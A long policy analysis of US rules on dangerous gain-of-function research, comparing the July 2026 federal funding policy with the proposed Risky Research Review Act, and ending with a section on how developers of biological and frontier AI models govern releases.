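Between banned and ordinary work, the policy puts potential DGOF research, which could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. A federal agency may fund it only after a review to ensure that it is not DGOF. The microbiologist who wants to know how a hospital bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic would go through these steps:

1. The microbiologist decides whether the project is DGOF, potential DGOF or neither, and attests to the answer in writing.
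2. If it might be either, the microbiologist and the university's institutional review entity (IRE), a new committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. The university attests that it has checked the proposal, and an official responsible for DGOF matters certifies that the application is truthful.
4. The funding agency looks for cases that the microbiologist and the university have missed.
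5. If the agency is considering funding a potential DGOF project, the microbiologist and the IRE write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, including any changes needed to keep the experiments outside the ban.
6. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB) studies these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days "to the extent practicable".
7. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the microbiologist is following the plan.

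An agency head can ask for a faster review of at most 30 days during a declared public health or agricultural emergency or when the research is critical to national security. The potential benefits must exceed the risks.

The IRE is a weaker check than it looks. The policy bars members with a conflict of interest in the research under review, but all the members may work for the university. It only encourages universities to include local people, whereas NIH's rules require biosafety committees to have at least two outside members. The IRE also writes its assessment together with the scientist whose project it is reviewing. The federal body will depend heavily on this assessment, much as NIAID depended on EcoHealth's explanations.

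It isn't clear which universities need an IRE. One clause covers institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for DGOF, but another covers every institution that receives federal money for life sciences. Under the wider clause, a small college with one grant for harmless research would have to find five qualified people. Campus safety staff have already told NIH that small institutions struggle to fill their biosafety committees.

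Most of the board's difficult decisions will be about the boundary between potential DGOF and DGOF. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer than HHS's "reasonably anticipated", which GAO had asked the department to explain for years. But the policy does not define the "substantial risk" that turns potential DGOF into DGOF. Most experts would call a 5% chance of making a virus spread better non-trivial. If that chance also counted as substantial, the project could receive no federal money; otherwise, it would need a safety plan.

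### Catching a missed project

The policy is much better designed than the HHS framework to catch projects that nobody refers for review. Agencies must send scientists' negative attestations, as well as positive ones, to the ITPRB, which may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative ones each year.

The policy lets the board audit up to 25% of negative attestations but sets no minimum, so the value of the audits depends on how many it does. Suppose scientists wrongly clear five dangerous projects in a year. The chance that the board picks at least one of them is about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) if it audits 25% of negative attestations, and about 5% if it audits 1%. After picking one, the board must still recognise the problem from the paperwork.

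Scientists must also keep checking their work after they receive the money. If a project may have become DGOF, the principal investigator must stop it immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. This improves on EcoHealth's duty to report "immediately", which was undefined. But EcoHealth's duty depended on a numerical growth limit, whereas the 24 hours start when research "may meet the definition", and honest scientists could disagree about when that was.

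A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as the university's, so one laboratory could put the whole university's grants at risk. Officials would probably hesitate to impose such a severe penalty on a major university, but the threat gives the university a strong reason to monitor its scientists.

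The policy also exposes institutions to the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly make false statements to get government money. Every new award must include a term making compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is one of the things the government must prove in such a case. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label helps to prove materiality but does not settle the question by itself. The Act allows triple damages. It also lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a laboratory technician could expose a false attestation that auditors never checked.

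The Act doesn't cover honest mistakes, since it requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The policy's text has no such limit for the five-year ban, so a scientist could apparently be banned for failing to notice something.

### How independent is the review body?

The funding agencies will set up the ITPRB together, so its name is somewhat misleading. Its members will be "officials and subject matter experts" from a long list of fields, including microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and biosecurity. The body must name them and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify whether an NIH official has a conflict when reviewing a project that NIH wants to fund. It also gives members no fixed terms or protection from dismissal.

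The board is still an improvement on the HHS panel in several ways.

| | HHS panel, 2017 to 2025 | ITPRB |
|---|---|---|
| Funders covered | HHS agencies | All federal agencies that fund life sciences |
| Projects it can see | Those a funding agency referred | Those that scientists, institutions or agencies flag, plus a sample of the rest |
| Main question | Does the project meet eight criteria? | Is the project outside the ban? |
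| Effect of its decision | Recommendation to the funder | Recommendation to the funder |
| Members | Secret | Must be named |
| Publication | Short descriptions of its cases | Annual public report on its recommendations |

The recommendation may carry more weight than the HHS panel's did, because an agency that rejects the ITPRB's finding that a project is DGOF would be funding something its own reviewers consider banned, while one that rejected the panel's advice would only have been disagreeing about whether a project was wise. The agency would still make the decision. According to GAO, two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would instead create an independent board with the power to approve or refuse the funding.

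Outsiders might not find out if an agency disagrees with the ITPRB. The public report will cover what the ITPRB recommended, while the agencies' own reports on the projects it reviewed go to the White House. Anyone could compare the recommendations with public databases of federal grants, as Edward Hammond did with university minutes, but only if the public report identifies the projects.

The White House also has a lot of control, because the Executive Office of the President must approve every agency's plan to carry out the policy and its officials are consulted on requests for faster review. This might stop an agency like NIH from being too lenient with its own projects. But it does not protect reviewers from political pressure to be more lenient or stricter, which is a serious omission after a year in which NIH's leadership overruled its specialists.

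The board's narrow task also limits what it can do. Its job is to confirm that a project falls outside the ban, not to judge whether the project is a good idea. The HHS panel had to ask whether a safer method would work equally well and whether the benefits justified the risks. The ITPRB will write its own criteria and could include these questions, but nothing requires it to.

### What pushes reviewers towards no

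Almost every penalty in the policy is for letting dangerous research through. A scientist can lose five years of funding for missing a dangerous project, and a university can face a fraud case for signing a false statement. There is no penalty for abandoning a safe study or for taking longer than 90 days to review one. The policy also gives scientists no way to appeal when the board advises against their project, whereas Canada lets a licence holder ask for three experts to review an adverse decision.

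Not everyone will flag too much. A confident scientist has good reason to attest that a project is ordinary, because flagging it means two assessments and months of delay. Cautious scientists with borderline projects are the most likely to give them up, since they can study a safer question and avoid both the review and the risk of punishment. Many researchers were similarly cautious during the 2014 pause.

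Those decisions will not appear in the ITPRB's annual report, which can give the number of projects the ITPRB advised against but not the number of proposals that scientists never wrote. But the policy requires agencies to recommend improvements to the oversight process each year, and the White House science office to review the policy at least every four years. Agencies and the science office could use these occasions to ask scientists what they dropped and why.

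The rules on foreign research leave even less to judgement. The policy bans federal money for any life sciences research conducted in a country of concern, such as China, and for research abroad by institutions or individuals on a government list. The ban would cover a study of wheat disease as well as an experiment with bird flu. No reviewer weighs the project, so the case for the ban rests on distrust of the countries' oversight and intentions. In other countries, agencies can fund research after checking that the laboratory meets American standards.

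### Work without federal money

According to the policy's opening paragraph, nobody should carry out research whose risks outweigh its benefits "in any circumstance". But the ban applies only to federal funding. Stopping all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research would take a new law, according to a footnote, and a group of officials will look at options for privately funded work.

Universities that take federal money must check all their life sciences projects against the definitions, whoever pays, and report potential DGOF and DGOF research to their main federal funder once a year. The policy strongly encourages them to prevent DGOF research but does not forbid them to do it with private money.

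Boston University said it had paid for its hybrid virus itself. Under the new policy, the university would have had to consider whether the virus was potential DGOF and, if so, tell NIH. But it could have reported the virus months after making it, and the ITPRB would have had no say. NIH would have known more than it did in 2022 but had little more power to prevent the work.

A company with no federal funding does not even have to report. The government encourages it to set up equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for future grants and contracts. That warning matters only to companies that want such funding or contracts. The policy also exempts research done entirely on a computer, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern.

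The government can influence private research without regulating it directly by threatening an institution's other grants. A Senate bill introduced in February 2025 would ban federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research, according to GAO. The ban would strongly deter universities, but it would also penalize cancer researchers for a decision made in the virology department, and it wouldn't deter a company that doesn't depend on grants.

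### Who likes the policy

The U.S. Government says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one, and that a public-facing review body will restore trust in research. It also says the policy is not intended to stop scientists from doing or publishing basic or applied work. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH welcomed "independent, top-down assessments" of projects that might make biological agents more harmful.

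Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, opposed prohibiting research in the United States, but he told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards making the rest of the world meet American standards. Infectious disease experts warned that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (Martonicz, 2026, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*).

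The most telling criticism came from people who want tighter rules. Some of them feared that the vague wording would confuse scientists about which studies the government will support, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The text of the rules supports their concern. It doesn't define "substantial risk" or make clear what role benefits play, and the government's claim to have removed subjectivity is hard to accept when nearly everything depends on a judgement about what "could" happen.

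ASM's warning is harder to assess. The ban will probably stop only a small amount of research if reviewers apply the consequences test sensibly, but it will stop a lot of ordinary microbiology if they apply it as NIH applied the executive order in 2025. ASM has an interest in the outcome, since its members do the research, but the tuberculosis suspensions are good evidence that reviewers could apply the test that way.

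### Past the deadlines

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the ITPRB and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced the review body or published the guidance, and NIH does not appear to have lifted the suspension. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page lists the flagged projects as paused.

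The delay may last longer even if agencies don't miss every deadline, because another clause gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance specific to their own work. Universities have until the same day to set up their IREs. Under NIH's July 2026 notice, a delay to either the guidance or the review body prolongs the suspension.

Even then, the paused projects will not restart automatically. NIH will process them as potential DGOF research, which requires a risk assessment, a safety plan and a review by the ITPRB. If the guidance came out on 16 January 2027 and the board received a project's documents that day and took its full 90 days, a tuberculosis study that NIH stopped in July 2025 could resume in mid-April 2027. The pause would have lasted about 21 months, and NIH research grants often last four or five years.

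## The Risky Research Review Act: a board whose decisions would bind

Under the July 2026 policy, the agency that wants to fund an experiment can overrule the reviewers who advise against it. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, want to take that power away. Their bill, the Risky Research Review Act (S. 854 in the Senate, H.R. 1864 in the House), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, and no federal agency could fund high-risk biology research without its approval. The bill is not law, and a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 has probably weakened one of its main protections.

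### Nine members and 25 staff

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create an independent agency with nine members: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. The president would appoint them for up to two four-year terms, after considering names suggested by the senior members of both parties on two congressional committees.

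No one who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could join the board. At most four of the nine members could have worked, as employees or subcontractors, for the Departments of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or NIAID, the NIH institute that handled all of the HHS panel's cases.

That limit doesn't cover the rest of NIH, the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. It also doesn't clearly cover university scientists funded by NIAID grants, since they are neither employees nor subcontractors of the institute. Separate conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover them. The board would write those rules with the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflicts of interest among federal officials, and check every member against them.

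Taking part in high-risk research would count as a potential conflict of interest for board members. In *A Risky Review of Research*, a critique of an earlier version of the bill, biosafety and biosecurity specialists Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) objected that such rules could exclude the people who understand the experiments best. The current text lets the board have a member with a conflict sit out a decision, so the objection applies mainly to the executive director, who cannot have done federally funded high-risk research in the previous three years.

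The board could hire up to 25 staff, and the bill authorises $30 million a year for it until 2035. Each agency would lend at least one full-time employee to help with technical questions, but agency employees could not influence a decision about research their own agency funds. That restriction is an improvement on 2012, when NIH officials set the agenda for the NSABB's meeting on research that NIH had paid for. GAO would audit the board periodically, and the two congressional committees could see any of its records.

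### The last word on what counts

The board's decisions would bind the agencies. The board would also have "final and ultimate authority" over whether a project is high-risk, which may matter even more. NIAID never had to overrule the HHS panel on EcoHealth Alliance's work, because it decided the panel did not need to review that work.

The bill defines high-risk research as work that may make a "high-consequence pathogen" spread more easily or cause worse disease, plus other dual-use research of concern on such pathogens. These pathogens include any that are likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them moderately or severely ill, as well as a list of named organisms. The list includes mpox, Ebola, all type A flu viruses except seasonal ones, and the group of coronaviruses that contains the SARS virus and its relatives in bats. Under the bill, NIH therefore could not have excluded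 EcoHealth's bat viruses on the grounds that nobody had shown they could infect humans. Bernard Moss's proposed mpox experiment would have qualified too, even though NIH both employed and funded him.

In other ways the category is narrower than what the July policy covers, since that policy can apply to any biological agent. The tuberculosis bacterium is not on the list, so most of the tuberculosis studies that NIH suspended in 2025 would probably not need the board's approval. But the board could add organisms and types of experiment by majority vote.

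Applicants would have to attest, under penalty of perjury, whether their research is high-risk. The agency would then certify that the answer, yes or no, was correct, and notify the board at least 30 days before making any life sciences award. The board could choose to review any of these proposals, and the agency could not release the money until the board had decided. No earlier American review body has had this much control over which proposals it reviews. Agencies could no longer keep a proposal from the board, though its 25 staff could not read every one closely.

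### One proposal, two paths

Suppose a university virologist asks NIH for money to alter a bird flu virus and learn what would let it spread among mammals. Under the bill:

1. The university attests that the work is high-risk and discloses who pays for its active research.
2. NIH reviews the science as usual. If it wants to fund the project, it certifies the attestation and sends the proposal to the board.
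3. The board has 120 days to decide. It can demand records from NIH, including classified ones, and consult a panel of outside scientists.
4. The members vote on whether NIH may fund the project. If all nine vote, five votes decide it.
5. By another majority vote, they set the minimum containment, security and staff-vetting requirements.
6. The executive director tells NIH the result within five days. NIH then has ten days to ask for a meeting, but it cannot overrule the board. If the answer is no, the director also notifies Congress.

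Under the July policy, the virologist and the university would write the risk assessment, the new federal review body (ITPRB) would make a recommendation, and NIH would decide (summarised in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026).

| | July 2026 policy | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment that makes bird flu spread among mammals | Banned if it could cause serious harm | Allowed if the board approves |
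| What reviewers can see | Flagged projects, plus up to 25% of the rest | Every proposed life sciences award |
| Time for review | 90 days where practicable | 120 days |
| Urgent research | Up to 30 days | 15 days, after which the agency may fund it temporarily |
| Who sets the safety conditions | The scientist and university propose a plan | The board sets minimum requirements |
| Who decides | The funding agency | The board |

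The bill is therefore stricter about who decides but more permissive about what they may approve. It bans no category of research, so a project that the July policy would rule out could go ahead if five members thought the benefits were great enough. The virologist might have to satisfy both sets of rules, because the board's approval would allow but not require NIH to fund the project, and the July policy's ban would remain until a president withdrew it.

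If the board missed its 120-day deadline for an ordinary project, the agency still could not fund the work without the board's approval. If it missed its 15-day deadline for research related to a public health emergency or a specific national security concern, the agency could go ahead for the time being. That exception is sensible when a disease is spreading, but it would let an agency start risky work without a decision by sending an urgent request to an overloaded board.

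### How the board would judge

The bill lists 11 things for the board to consider, including threats to public health and national security, the risks from the organism and from the information, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether a safer method would yield the same benefits. The list covers much more than the ITPRB has to consider, and it addresses misuse as well as accidents.

However, no single factor is decisive, whereas each criterion was under the HHS framework. The board could lawfully approve a project whose risks exceeded its benefits, or refuse one whose benefits exceeded its risks. This flexibility makes sense when nobody can measure risks and benefits precisely, but it would also make it hard to show that the board had decided wrongly. The bill gives scientists no appeal, and only the agency can ask for a meeting.

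Public reporting should help, but the drafting has a flaw. The board must publish its findings and decisions every year and name each institution that proposed the work. But the first report is due 360 days after the board sets up its panel of outside scientists, and the bill says only that the board "may" set one up. A board that never did so could apparently avoid publishing any reports, although it would still have to brief Congress every quarter.

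The timetable has a worse flaw: the ban on funding high-risk research without the board's approval would start 180 days after the bill became law, but the board could not approve anything until 270 days after. For at least 90 days, no agency could make a new award for high-risk research. If the board took its full 120 days to review the first projects, approvals might not come until seven months after the ban began. The United States has already had one halt with nobody to review the projects, and Congress could avoid a second by changing one of the two start dates.

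### Two committee votes

Paul introduced the first version in July 2024 and revised it with Peters, who then chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. The revision clarified the definitions and gave the board the final decision on classification. The committee approved it by 8 votes to 1 on 25 September 2024, according to its report, *Risky Research Review Act* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2024). The full Senate never voted on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025).

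The two senators introduced the present version on 5 March 2025, and the committee, now chaired by Paul, approved it on 30 July by 11 votes to 2. The committee clerk's record, *Business Meeting on July 30, 2025* (Kilbride, 2025), lists Democrats Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin as voting against. Four other Democrats voted in favour, one by proxy.

The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 17 September 2025. The official GovInfo (2025) record, last updated in January 2026, shows no action after that, and the House version was still with the committees that had received it the day it was introduced. In February 2026 the bill's supporters were still waiting for a Senate vote. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

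### The case for a veto

The Senate committee's main argument was that agencies judged their own research. Even the White House policy of May 2024 would have let them decide what counted as high-risk and sometimes waive the extra review. The committee also said the problem extended beyond NIH. The Defense Department's inspector general could not determine how much department money had gone to research abroad on enhancing dangerous pathogens, because the department's systems for tracking grants and contracts were too limited.

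In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, Redfield and Moffit (2026) want an independent commission to take final approval away from NIH. Robert Redfield is a former director of the CDC, and both men work with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They believe COVID-19 probably began with a laboratory experiment, but their argument about NIH does not depend on it. They point out that any president can reverse an executive order, whereas a law lasts until Congress changes it. This argument is strong because the 2024 policy was replaced before it could be tested, and universities have had to prepare for two sets of rules in just over two years.

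### The case against this one

Koblentz and colleagues accept that the revised 2024 bill was better than the original, but they still oppose it. Their biggest objection is that, as they read it, the bill would let the board veto any federally funded life sciences research, however harmless. Federal agencies spent $42.5 billion on such research in 2020.

The bill is unclear about whether the board could refuse projects that aren't high-risk. The board may call in any proposal, but the factors it must weigh all concern high-risk research, which suggests that it could refuse only high-risk projects. The board would also have the final say on what the definitions mean, so it would decide the limits of its own power. A better version would let the board review any proposal but require it to release the money promptly if the project turned out not to be high-risk. That would keep the bill's best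 feature, the power to catch missed projects, without giving the board a general veto over biology.

Their other main worry is delay. They estimate that the process could add 150 days, the 30 days' notice plus the board's 120. But the board's 120 days start when it receives the notice, so the two periods overlap and the figure should be about 120. Their point about ordinary grants is stronger. Agencies would have to certify every negative attestation, and an employee who knowingly broke that rule would face disciplinary action and permanently lose any security clearance. Although the penalty is only for deliberate violations, officials afraid of making a mistake may send the board far too many projects.

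The critics welcomed the addition of a biosafety expert, whom the original bill had left out, and wanted someone with practical laboratory experience. One seat still seems too few for a board that would set the minimum containment level for every project it reviewed. The staff or an outside panel could provide more biosafety expertise, but the bill requires only that staff have expertise in life sciences or national security.

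They also fear political interference. Paul has been one of the most prominent supporters of the view that research in Wuhan led to COVID-19, and the bill lets the board audit research that agencies funded before it existed. The committees' access to all of the board's records could help expose it if it were too lenient, but members might hesitate to approve an unpopular project if a hostile senator could read their deliberations.

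The bill's most important gap is privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes such research as generally outside federal policy, and the bill would not change that. Boston University said it used its own funds to make its hybrid virus, so it could have done so without asking the board. Koblentz and colleagues warn that a slow and intrusive board would give scientists a reason to seek private or foreign funding with less oversight. Most university scientists would find this difficult because they rely heavily on federal grants, but the few who managed it might be doing the research that most needed the board's review.

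### What the Supreme Court changed

The bill tries to protect members from political pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, misconduct or incapacity. The president would have to explain any dismissal to Congress within ten days and normally publish the explanation. When Paul and Peters introduced the bill, Congress had used similar clauses for decades to protect the heads of independent agencies, relying on a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

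The court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, despite a clause that allowed dismissal only for cause. The court held by six votes to three that the clause was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove the officers who use it. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

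The court did not fully define executive power, and it left the status of some other officials undecided. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of commissions that exercise executive power.

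The clause would probably fail if a dismissed member went to court. The board's defenders could argue that it differs from the FTC because it would mostly give orders to other parts of the government, while the court declared that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". But the board would also issue regulations and decide whether private universities could receive grants. Controlling how the president's own departments spend their money looks, if anything, closer to the core of executive power. A new board also has no historical tradition to appeal to.

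The rest of the bill could survive without the board members' protection from removal. NIH still could not overrule the board, and agencies would still need its approval. The board would be independent of the funders, but a president who disliked its decisions could replace its members.

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over a commission, but they would protect this board only in part. One is a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present for a decision, which the bill lacks. A quorum would stop a president from dismissing most of the board and deciding cases through two or three loyal members. But it would also let a president halt all high-risk research by leaving seats empty, since no agency could fund that research without a vote. Requiring more than a simple majority for approval would guard against a lenient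 board but not an overcautious one.

Requiring Senate confirmation of every member would work in both directions. Redfield and Moffit write as though the bill already requires this, but its text is clear only about the executive director. Congress could also make the president publish reasons for every dismissal. The bill as drafted requires this only for dismissals for cause, so a president who fired a member without giving a cause might not have to explain it.

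### One agency for everything

Some critics of the bill want a body with a wider remit. GAO has long recommended a single federal entity to assess high-containment laboratories. That entity would not approve experiments, so it would complement the board. GAO reports that HHS and other departments carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations it made on pathogen research over the past decade, which makes their failure to act on the recommendation for a single entity more striking.

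David Gillum, one of the bill's three critics, proposes a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency, according to a reply to his article in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (Issues in Science and Technology). The agency would take over the Federal Select Agent Program from HHS and the Department of Agriculture, keep a register of all level 3 and level 4 laboratories, run a national system for reporting accidents and investigate the serious ones. It would also review work on the most dangerous pathogens, whoever funded it. To avoid a conflict of interest, it would not carry out or fund high-risk research.

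*An Independent Bioresponsibility Agency for Safe and Secure Life Sciences Research* (2025), from Texas A&M's Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center, recommends a similar agency for pathogen research done in the United States or paid for by its government. The centre wants to combine regulation with technical help and let laboratories report accidents without being punished. Canada already protects laboratories that report accidents, and Britain has shown that inspection can be moved away from a laboratory's customer.

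| | Paul and Peters's board | GAO's single entity | National agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers private research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can stop a project | Yes, by blocking federal money | No | Yes, under new legal powers |
| Inspects laboratories | No | Evaluates them | Yes |
| Collects accident reports | No | Not its main task | Yes |

A national agency could catch things that the board could not. In Reedley, California, officials found an unlicensed laboratory storing human pathogens without proper safeguards. No grant reviewer would have found it, because the company did not need a research grant to keep the samples. An agency with a register and a right of entry might have found it if somebody had reported the laboratory or an inspector had noticed it.

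The wider plan has its own drawbacks. Congress would have to transfer staff, money and legal powers from several departments that would rather keep them, and regulate companies that have so far escaped oversight. A single agency would also set the rules, inspect laboratories and approve experiments, so if it were weak or politically captured, it would do more damage than a weak board. *Trump v. Slaughter* would apply to its leaders as well. Britain accepted a plan for a much smaller change, a single legal framework, but that framework never replaced its separate rules.

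The board is easier to create than a national agency, and a Senate committee has approved it twice. Congress could set it up now and move it into a national agency later, but only if the new law allowed that. Otherwise, legislators might consider the problem dealt with while private research remained outside the system.

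## AI models for biology: the developer decides

Biosafety committees, inspectors and federal reviewers mostly oversee work on organisms in laboratories. Scientists now do part of that work on computers, using AI models that predict what a genetic change will do or propose new DNA sequences. The developer of such a model usually decides whether to release it, and no American regulator has to approve the release first.

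### Where the federal ban stops

The July 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research largely exempts "purely computational" work, which the U.S. Government says includes building biological models and using them to design new forms of organisms. The policy applies once a proposal includes a plan to make or modify a dangerous organism based on the computer work. A federally funded scientist can therefore design a dangerous virus on a computer without a federal review, but needs one to get money to make it.

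There are sensible reasons for the exemption. A sequence on a screen cannot infect anyone, and the same tools help scientists design vaccines and drugs. But the exemption fits badly with the rest of the policy, which can treat an experiment as dangerous because its results would help an attacker, since a computer can produce that kind of information too.

The policy calls for the White House science office to convene a group of officials to monitor developments that combine AI and biology, rather than imposing a ban. It sets no date for convening the group and gives it no power to stop anything.

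According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. This would add a check when a design is made into physical DNA, regardless of who funded the work or which model produced the design, but developers would still decide which models to release.

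### What the Evo 2 team left out

Evo 2 is a well-documented biological design model. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, led the project, which trained the model on DNA from all branches of life. Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and can generate new DNA sequences.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, explain that they trained the model without viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, because of the risk of misuse. They checked that the model performed poorly on those viruses, then published it with its code and training data for anyone to download.

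The team made both choices itself. A university biosafety committee has no duty to review software. Leaving out the viruses was a reasonable precaution, but it makes the model less helpful to scientists studying influenza or HIV. No independent reviewer had to consider whether the team had excluded too much or too little, and another team could make a different choice.

The decision to publish mattered even more, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A funder can stop paying for an experiment halfway through, and a regulator can suspend a laboratory's licence, but a reviewer has to act before a model is openly released.

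Designs from such models can already be turned into working viruses. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used the Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria, then made some that worked. These viruses do not infect people. Laboratory rules cover work like this once somebody makes the DNA, but they do not cover the release of the model that designed it.

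### Thresholds the companies set

General-purpose AI models can also help with biology, and the companies that build the most capable ones have published frameworks for handling the risk. In each framework, the company defines thresholds of ability and promises extra protection for models that reach them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

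OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two similar levels, called High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one threshold for help that could lead to severe harm, and a lower one for attacks that would be significant but not severe.

The companies' promises differ more than their thresholds. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. At its higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it alone.

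Each company also decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and sometimes concludes that it has. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It released the model two days later, having judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient.

The company can also change the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes so quickly, but it also lets developers change limits they have promised to observe.

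### Who signs off

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses | The "appropriate governance function" |
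| Who may overrule | The board and an outside trust must approve in one situation | The board | The framework names nobody |

Much like the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board has real power because it can reverse their decisions, but doing so means overruling its own chief executive.

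Outsiders may not be able to tell who does the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's scaling policy, normally make the decision. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors.

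The risk report needs approval from both the board and the trust if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks. This is a good safeguard because that argument is especially tempting to a company under commercial pressure.

The trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger one. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a release.

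Google DeepMind's framework does not identify the body that accepts the remaining risk. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, since the section is a single paragraph and names no person or committee.

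### What outsiders can do

Governments have set up institutes to test AI models, but the institutes work mainly by agreement with the companies. For example, OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is a research body, not a regulator, so it cannot block a release the way Britain's laboratory inspectors can stop an experiment.

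Private biosecurity specialists such as SecureBio do similar work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks before OpenAI released its latest flagship model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported a weakness in one safeguard on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the final report followed on 13 November, four days before the model's release.

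The advice made a difference, and SecureBio chose its own methods. But OpenAI could have released the model anyway, and the public summary appeared on 2 December, two weeks after the release.

State laws are compulsory, but they mainly require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

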